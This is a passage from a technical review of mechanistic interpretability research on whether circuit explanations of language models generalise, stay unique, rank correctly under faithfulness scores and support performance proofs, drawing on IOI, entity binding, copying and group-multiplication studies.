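Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when the sentence repeats both names, but they didn't run the circuit on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that "Mary" and "John" each occurred twice. In a longer version, they added that Mary sat on a bench.

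The three-step recipe should fail on these sentences. Removing every repeated name leaves no name, and removing only the most frequent one should produce "John" on the longer version. The table gives the average preference for "Mary" over "John" (the logit difference) for the model, the original circuit, and an extended circuit described below.

| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
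|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did far better than the recipe predicts, and better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers evaluate circuits. The IOI circuit includes the Duplicate Token Heads only at the second "John", because that is the only repeated name in the original sentences. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore also removes the information that "Mary" is repeated. This leaves the circuit with only one repeated name to suppress, "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but inside the circuit it attends mostly to "John".

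The model's preference for "Mary" fell by 39% with one extra mention of Mary and by 65% with two, but it still favoured "Mary" on average. This result matches neither the circuit, which implies that the extra mentions should make little difference, nor the recipe, which implies that the model should have no basis for choosing "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then used the original method to search for new circuits on the longer sentences. The new circuits contained the same 26 heads and recovered a little under 80% of the model's preference. They added 10 connections to the original 110 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, most of which also kept their functions, but less fair for the original circuit, which would have misled anyone who used it to predict the model's behaviour.

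The model also did better on these sentences when "Mary" came before "John", although the order of the names isn't part of the recipe. This is apparently because one early head mostly attends to whichever name comes first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that the order matters on standard IOI sentences too. It traced a separate circuit for each prompt, and in GPT-2 these circuits fell into groups according to which name came first. In Pythia, another language model, the circuits depended more on the wording.

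### Transfer between versions of a task

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) contains the most systematic test of transfer. It used GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects in boxes ("the rose is in box C") and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains.

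Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the difficulty, the sentence structure or the kind of word. For example, an IOI sentence might mention three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For each variant, an automated method found a circuit made up of 5% of the model's connections. They then tested that circuit on a related variant and compared it with the variant's own circuit:

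shortfall = F(own circuit) − F(transferred circuit)

Here F is the faithfulness score defined earlier, measured for both circuits on the same held-out prompts. A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
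| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. That total mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs, and a "failed" transfer may involve only a small shortfall. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The two sets of questions used the same lists and differed only in the position of the object they asked about. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

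When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the circuit for the harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs plus something extra, or the two variants may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. Addition looks like the first case, since a Llama circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work on sums of three. The seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model does one task in different ways. They include IOI pairs in all three models.

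Other work also suggests that circuits often transfer to some new prompts but not others. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) found circuits in a Qwen model for seven tasks involving ordered lists, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. All seven passed the sufficiency test on the prompts used to select them, but only three scored above 0.80 on held-out prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive. They transferred well when only the sentences or only the type of answer changed, but not when both did.

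A circuit found on one prompt can have the opposite effect on another. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 for making verbs agree with their subjects. On one sentence about teachers, the full model gave plural verbs 12 percentage points more probability than singular ones. On the same sentence, a circuit taken from a sentence about senators gave singular verbs 22 points more than plural ones. They used this one pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

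Subject-verb agreement also provides the best counterexample. The circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) worked on other templates, on natural sentences and on 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. It also kept working after most changes to the sentence, but not when an adverb was added before the verb. Activations from more complex templates could control agreement in the simplest template, but not the other way around.

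Successful transfer can be misleading too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks and five models. They found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were very consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. A circuit may therefore transfer because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more from prompt to prompt.

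### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

Most methods for finding circuits average each connection's importance over all the prompts and return one circuit. If the model handles some prompts differently, the average hides this. Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts. In Llama, neither task's circuit worked on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture did as well as the addition circuit on addition, scoring 0.92, and better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.60.

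The mixed circuit was mostly the addition and entity-binding circuits put together. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. This suggests that Llama doesn't use one mechanism for both tasks, although someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that it does.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before finding a circuit for each group. For each prompt, they estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. They then group prompts that rely on similar connections, without using task or variant labels.

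This separated different tasks perfectly. For instance, in a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2, each of the seven groups contained prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping.

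The circuits found on those groups were less clearly separate. In four of the seven cases, each circuit worked mainly on its own variant, and a fifth case showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. For pairs where transfer had worked in at least one direction, grouping by connections was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups within a task, because the grouping method otherwise made too many, and researchers studying a new task wouldn't know that number.

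The method also depends on accurate estimates of each connection's importance. Even with those, someone has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common and decide which group a new prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues leave both problems open and treat the groups as hypotheses about how the model works.

### Reproducing the model's errors

A circuit can also fail to explain prompts that use the original templates. GPT-2 small gets a few of the original IOI sentences wrong, and an explanation of its behaviour should cover those too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits do so by scoring them separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. A circuit matches an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model.

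A circuit can have a high overall score without explaining any of the model's errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and circuits found by three automated methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning). They replaced everything outside each circuit with averages, and the table shows how often each circuit then agreed with the model.

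| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Agreement when it is narrowly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand (26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

Guessing between the two names would match half of the model's errors. The circuit built by hand matched 15%, giving the right name on the other 85% of sentences where the model gave the wrong one. The EAP-IG circuit matched many more errors, but still fewer than half, and the other two automated circuits matched slightly fewer than the one built by hand. All three automated methods selected circuits to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, not to produce the right answers.

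The last column tests whether the circuit could be failing to reproduce the model's errors just because they are close decisions. The model usually makes errors by a small margin. If it scores "John" 0.1 above "Mary", a circuit that is slightly inaccurate in a random direction could easily reverse the choice, but it would rarely reverse a correct answer with a margin of 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a correct answer with a margin within 0.1 of each error's, and found one for 805 of the 884 errors.

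On IOI, the gap remained. Circuits still agreed with 82% to 95% of the narrowly correct answers, and their agreement on errors hardly changed. The gap also remained when Zhang and colleagues used other kinds of ablation, although it shrank for the hand-built circuit when they took the replacements from individual prompts. In that case, agreement was 71% on correct answers and 40% on errors.

On multiple-choice science questions, differences in margin often better explained why circuits agreed with fewer of the model's errors than its correct answers. One circuit in Llama, which kept 2% of the connections, agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But it agreed with only 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors, so the low agreement was not specific to errors. In Gemma, on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained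 at some circuit sizes after accounting for margin. A few circuits showed no such gap. On the docstring task, one automatically found circuit agreed with 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully account for the gap either. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma for the harder science questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of Gemma's correct answers but 54.4% of its errors. For IOI, Zhang and colleagues made errors count for half of the total when they searched for a circuit with ACDC. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

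Adding back missing heads worked much better. Starting from the circuit built by hand, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, and added 63 of them. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, on which the model made 225 errors. The circuit's agreement with the model on those errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, which is 137 more errors matched, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

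Random additions of the same size and structure matched between 17% and 41% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the repeated name's score, which makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often. At the same level of agreement on correct answers, this matched only 20.4% of the errors. So the added heads helped to identify which sentences the model gets wrong, not just how often it makes mistakes. They may reduce agreement on correct answers slightly more than the main test suggests, since it fell by 0.85 points in a further check on 5,200 sentences.

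Zhang and colleagues also traced how the added heads produce errors. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". Some of the added heads read the object, and their output changes what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on. The Name Mover Heads then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information about the object with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. Keeping the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed during this swap removed 68 of those corrections. Five heads in the first layer also change how later heads find the correct name, and this separate effect alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

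This fits the earlier failures with kisses and necklaces. The object affects which name GPT-2 small chooses, but the three-step recipe doesn't mention it.

### False, or stated too broadly?

These failures count against different claims in the explanation of IOI. One claim is that the circuit contains nearly everything the model uses to choose between the names on the original templates. The necklace sentences and the missing errors show that this is false, because those sentences come from the same kind of template. Restricting the explanation to IOI sentences doesn't help, because it would still have to exclude the sentences that the model gets wrong, and nobody can identify those from the templates alone.

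The claims about what the heads do have held up better. The Name Mover Heads still copy names when the model makes an error, but they receive signals that the original explanation left out. The same heads are also mainly responsible for the model's output when both names occur twice. An engineer looking for where GPT-2 small selects the name would still be right to examine them.

Casper's sentence and the extra mentions of Mary mainly show that the recipe was stated too broadly. It could still be a good summary of sentences with exactly two names, one of which occurs twice. Similarly, the circuit for finding the first of eight objects may be accurate, but it would be wrong to call it Qwen's entity-binding circuit. In both cases, a narrower claim would fit the evidence. But if researchers narrow a claim after every failure, no result can count against it, so they need to state its scope before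 they test it.

A narrower explanation is also less useful, because someone with a new prompt has to know whether the explanation applies. The prompt's appearance may not help, since asking about the eighth object instead of the first made a circuit fail. One alternative is to measure whether the model uses the circuit on the new prompt, as de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

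For each of 13 models, one study found the 1% of MLP units that contribute most to sums written in digits, then estimated how much those units contributed to each sum written in words. In 12 of the models, these units contributed significantly more to the English sums the model got right than to those it got wrong. The answer was almost always wrong when they contributed little, and when they contributed a lot it was more likely to be right but could still be wrong. So a circuit's failure to transfer can be a sign that the model will probably fail too.

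The method doesn't need the right answers, but it does need a format in which the model already does well. Llama's uncertainty about the next token, which is easier to compute, predicted errors about as well as the circuit did in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. The circuit still added some information in all three languages. De Varda and colleagues don't yet have a theory of when the relationship between the circuit and errors should hold.

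## When several explanations pass the tests, which is right?

Several explanations can pass every test, even on a single set of prompts. Two circuits with different parts can both reproduce a model's behaviour, and one circuit can fit several accounts of what its parts compute. It is hard to say how often this happens in a language model, because nobody can test all of its possible circuits.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One procedure checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both conditions. Another checks whether only the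 first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then accepts either. The two procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as most circuit studies do. They ran each possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

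They then started from the two procedures above instead and looked for neurons that might carry out their steps. To test each match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. So two contradictory explanations of the same network can both pass a demanding intervention test.

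Some of these differences are probably trivial. Every subnetwork that works counts as a circuit, so adding a harmless connection to one produces another. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When one network had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They don't know whether language models have this problem to the same degree, but they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models should show why.

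Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more component than a completely different one. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the network, which is close to Casper's standard. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations make the same predictions about everything an engineer wants to do to the network. Explanations that place the same step in different neurons may predict different results when someone removes one of those neurons.

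### Circuits as products of the search

A search can also produce a working circuit that the full network never used. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) took a large image classifier with random weights and, without training those weights, searched for connections to delete. The remaining connections classified photographs as accurately as ResNet-34, a standard trained classifier. The full network could not recognise photographs before the search, so the ability came from choosing which connections to keep.

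Casper inferred that a circuit found in a trained model might also be a product of the search. The weight-sparse circuit that learned to answer "when" or "is" depending on a name's gender shows that this can happen. The risk is probably lower for a circuit like the one for IOI. Wang and colleagues traced it step by step through interventions on the full model, which involved far fewer choices than an automated search over every connection.

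Testing whether a circuit is necessary helps rule out circuits that work only because the search removed the right things around them, since ablating such a circuit from the full model need not harm the behaviour. Shi and colleagues (2024) devised statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it has superfluous parts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite that work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Their own study shows that circuits can do well on both and still differ greatly from one another.

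### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth word next. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band, based on how often they occur in the model's training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

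For each condition, the researchers ran an automated search three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes a connection if doing so hardly changes the output. Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75.

The circuits nevertheless looked different, mostly because rerunning the search produced different circuits. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections, while two from the same band shared only slightly more, 38.5%. The difference was statistically significant, so someone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the model handles rare words differently.

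To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. The supposedly specialised connections were therefore helping with copying in general.

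In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied internal activations between prompts from different bands and checked whether the output followed the copied activations. In the four larger models, the output did so at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

They also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task in which a cue indicated whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Separate ablations showed that six of these transformers used different parts for the two rules. In all six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. This makes the result for rare and common words more convincing, although two mechanisms in a large language model might be harder to tell apart.

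In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found on more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits having more connections. That seems plausible, because in a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

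These findings undermine the idea that a task has a single circuit, but they support the claim that the model has a common mechanism for copying. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, so a connection in one published diagram could easily be missing from another. However, all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b that attend to the word to be copied, as induction heads do, were part of the core that all five conditions shared. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable.

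An engineer could therefore trust the account of copying more than any single connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select. It remains unclear whether the model has several independent routes to the answer or whether each search returns a different part of the same route.

### Evaluating connections or whole components

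Source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, hides this variation because it preserves everything a component in the circuit sends out. Suppose a component sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. A source-level evaluation keeps all ten, so the other nine can help produce the answer. An edge-level evaluation keeps only the connection in the circuit and ablates the other nine.

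When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12%. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, it was about 97%. This 85-point gap was the largest they found, and the gap in the smallest model was 22 points. Someone who saw only the higher figure would think the shared connections were almost a complete explanation.

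Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to test whether certain components are enough to do a task, but it can't support a diagram that also marks which connections matter.

### Does the better circuit get the higher score?

When researchers have several candidate circuits, they usually choose the most faithful one. Miller and colleagues had already shown that faithfulness scores change with the details of the ablation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether ranking circuits by these scores can also give the wrong order.

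The study compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's next-token probabilities were to the full model's. The study then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a permissible year. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

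On tasks that included IOI and greater-than, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits from four automated methods, depending on the method. Taken alone, this result is a fairly mild warning, because the higher-scoring circuits in these pairs were on average only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse. One point is about one prompt in 100, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. The two measures also assess different things, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely overall but still get a few close decisions wrong.

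Other ablations made the problem much worse. Geng and colleagues edited the published greater-than circuit by swapping some of its connections for others, keeping its size the same. Resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits, while zero ablation misranked 53.4%, so choosing by the zero-ablation score was no better than chance. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was 25.5 points worse on average.

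Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%. Changing the metric did little to help. Across the automated methods, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs when the score compared probabilities for all tokens, and 16.4% or 17.6% with two other metrics.

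The researchers attribute some of the misranking to what they call context distortion, which is similar to spoofing. The components inside a circuit still respond to the replacement values that reach them from outside it, so a circuit may score highly because it works well on unusual inputs, even if it is a worse match for the model in normal use.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the difference in behaviour was at least half a point and the error persisted on new prompts. For each pair, they restored the original signals on some connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, then checked the successful ones on the new prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, restoring at least one of these sets put the better circuit first. In 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the available groups of connections,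 typically the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking. But the researchers searched for restorations that would reverse the order, so the 96% doesn't measure how often distortion is the main cause. Restoring signals doesn't give a better score either, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit couldn't compute. The measure of behaviour also relies on resampling, and a circuit can give the model's answers without working as the model does. The study therefore shows that faithfulness can favour a worse imitation of the model, but not that it favours the wrong mechanism.

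### What statistics can certify

Even a suitable score needs enough data. Researchers often stop testing when the results look good, or report the best of several circuits. Both habits make chance successes more likely, as does browsing through thousands of neurons. One remedy for picking the best is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, so that each of 20 circuits has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%.

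*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this correction and others to causal tests of explanations. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The method then calculates a range for the average score that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results. It certifies the claim once the whole range is above a chosen threshold.

Asiaee tested IOI circuits with between 3 and 13 attention heads. Copying a circuit's activations from the original prompt into an altered one recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. It took 110 samples to certify that the 3-head circuit recovers at least 90%, and 102 samples to certify the same for the 13-head circuit. Both claims are well supported, but we can't tell from them which circuit is the right explanation. Copying activations this way is also the less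 strict kind of sufficiency test, and Asiaee caps the score at 100%, so the results don't show whether a circuit overshoots.

A certificate also depends on the interventions it covers. Asiaee compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a simplified version that kept half of the neurons in one layer. When each of those neurons had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Reporting only one of these figures could mislead readers about how closely the simplified network matches the original.

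Asiaee therefore distinguishes estimating a score accurately from identifying the right causal structure. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often fail to separate the two. For example, to conclude from a successful patch that they have found the model's mechanism, researchers must assume that the patch did not work through a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of IOI, and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. An audit of 30 papers gave a similar result, but its coders worked from abstracts and basic details, so it is weak evidence of what the full papers discussed. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers list their assumptions and test at least one, which would take little work and would help readers see where a rival explanation could fit.

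### Compact proofs

Researchers can also compare explanations by the performance guarantees they support. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. The proof uses the explanation to simplify the model and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. A good explanation leaves out little that matters, so it should give a higher guarantee, a proof that takes less computation, or both. A bad one leads to a weak guarantee or a proof that takes more computation, but the guarantee is still true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade any causal explanation, however researchers found it, on both accuracy and simplicity.

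Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLPs, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. A short explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as 20.

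The simplest proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 possible inputs (64⁴). This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the number of inputs grows too quickly for the method to work on larger problems.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average over the numbers in the sequence. This means that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on more varied ones. For example, the proof covers 12, 40, 7, 20 by checking sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 20 and 7, 40, 7, 20. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They check that pattern and put an upper limit on the harm any departure from it could do.

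| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every possible input | 99.9% | 141 trillion (2⁴⁷) |
| Cubic | How the model's paths combine | 95.3% | 34 million (2²⁵) |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million (2²¹) |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes even less computation but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. That is still informative, since a program that always answered 63 would be right only 6% of the time. Other short proofs guaranteed accuracies ranging from almost zero to 67.5%, depending on how they handled the leftover errors.

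The guarantees also tended to be higher for models that the explanation fitted better. In some models, attention came closer to depending only on the size of the number, and the short proofs that relied on this pattern generally gave higher guarantees for those models without being longer. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the models fitted the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Unlike a faithfulness score, a guarantee doesn't depend on a choice of replacement values, because the proof has to allow for the worst ones.

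Having to allow for the worst case is also the main obstacle to using the method on large models. Suppose 100 small errors each push a score up or down by 1 at random. They will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 if it can't rule out that all the errors push the same way. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their one-layer model. When they approximated several of its matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

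A large model has many more layers in which errors could build up, and there may be no short explanation for why they don't. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. The method also needs an exact definition of correct behaviour, which is easy to give for picking the largest of four numbers but not for answering a question helpfully. In this case, the proofs also did not lead to major new insight into the models.

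### How do small networks multiply group elements?

Researchers have already used compact proofs in one dispute over competing explanations. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few conditions. For example, the ways of shuffling five cards form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Researchers have trained small networks to take two members of a group and output their combination.

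Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each member *a* of a finite group by a matrix M(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining members: M(a)M(b) = M(ab). On this account, the network scores each possible answer *c* like this:

score(c) = trace[M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹]

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible here. Chughtai and colleagues supported this account by examining the networks' weights and outputs and by running ablations. A group has several suitable families of matrices, and they found that which ones a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. So they, too, found different circuits carrying out a common method.

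*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offered a different explanation of such networks. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. If we sort these shuffles by where the top card ends up, we get five sets of 24, and each set is a coset. On this account, neurons respond to the coset a shuffle belongs to, and the network combines many of these clues to work out the answer.

The same neuron can fit both explanations. If three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a matrix can describe. Where that matrix sends the first corner depends only on where the shuffle sends the first card, and so only on the coset. A neuron that responds to the first corner's new position therefore carries information about both the matrix and the coset, and we can't tell which explanation is better by looking at when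 it fires.

A later account, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), draws on both ideas. It uses sets of points like the triangle's corners, which the matrices only rearrange, and it tests the result with a compact proof. The proof uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It then calculates the right answer's lead over every other score in that network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and no score differs by more than 2, the right answer still leads by at least 1 (5 − 2 − 2) in the real network, so the real network is also right.

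The coset explanation could shorten such a proof. If a neuron has the same activation for every shuffle in a coset, the proof needs to check only one shuffle from each coset, or 5 instead of 120. But gaps in the explanation made it hard to write a compact proof this way. The later account gave useful guarantees for a majority of the trained networks.

That is a good reason to prefer the later account, since it describes enough of what those networks do to support a guarantee. The earlier explanations could still be correct, because an explanation can describe some neurons accurately and leave out too much for a proof. The remaining networks may work in another way, or they may follow the same method less neatly. Where the proof succeeds, it guarantees only the network's accuracy, and a different explanation might one day guarantee the same accuracy with less computation.

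## Do explanations help to forecast what a model will do?

Explanations that fit the same observations can still give different forecasts for new inputs, so researchers can choose between them by comparing those forecasts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model writes the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word and wants to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men.

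Suppose that in the researcher's data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an undesirable bias, whereas the neuron's part in choosing the word doesn't imply bias if it detects men. A sentence about a male nurse would help settle the question, because only the label "male" predicts that the neuron will fire. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be predictive, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

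### Counterfactual simulatability

People who rely on a model mostly need to predict its output, not a neuron's activation. An explanation of one output has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict the model's outputs on related inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured this for explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

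Chen and colleagues count how often the reader's expectation is correct:

precision = (related inputs on which the reader's inference matches the output) / (related inputs on which the explanation lets the reader infer an output)

They also measure generality, which is how varied those related inputs are. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question could be perfectly precise but of little use.

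Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to get there, but it said no. On yes/no questions, the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

### The same forecaster without the explanation

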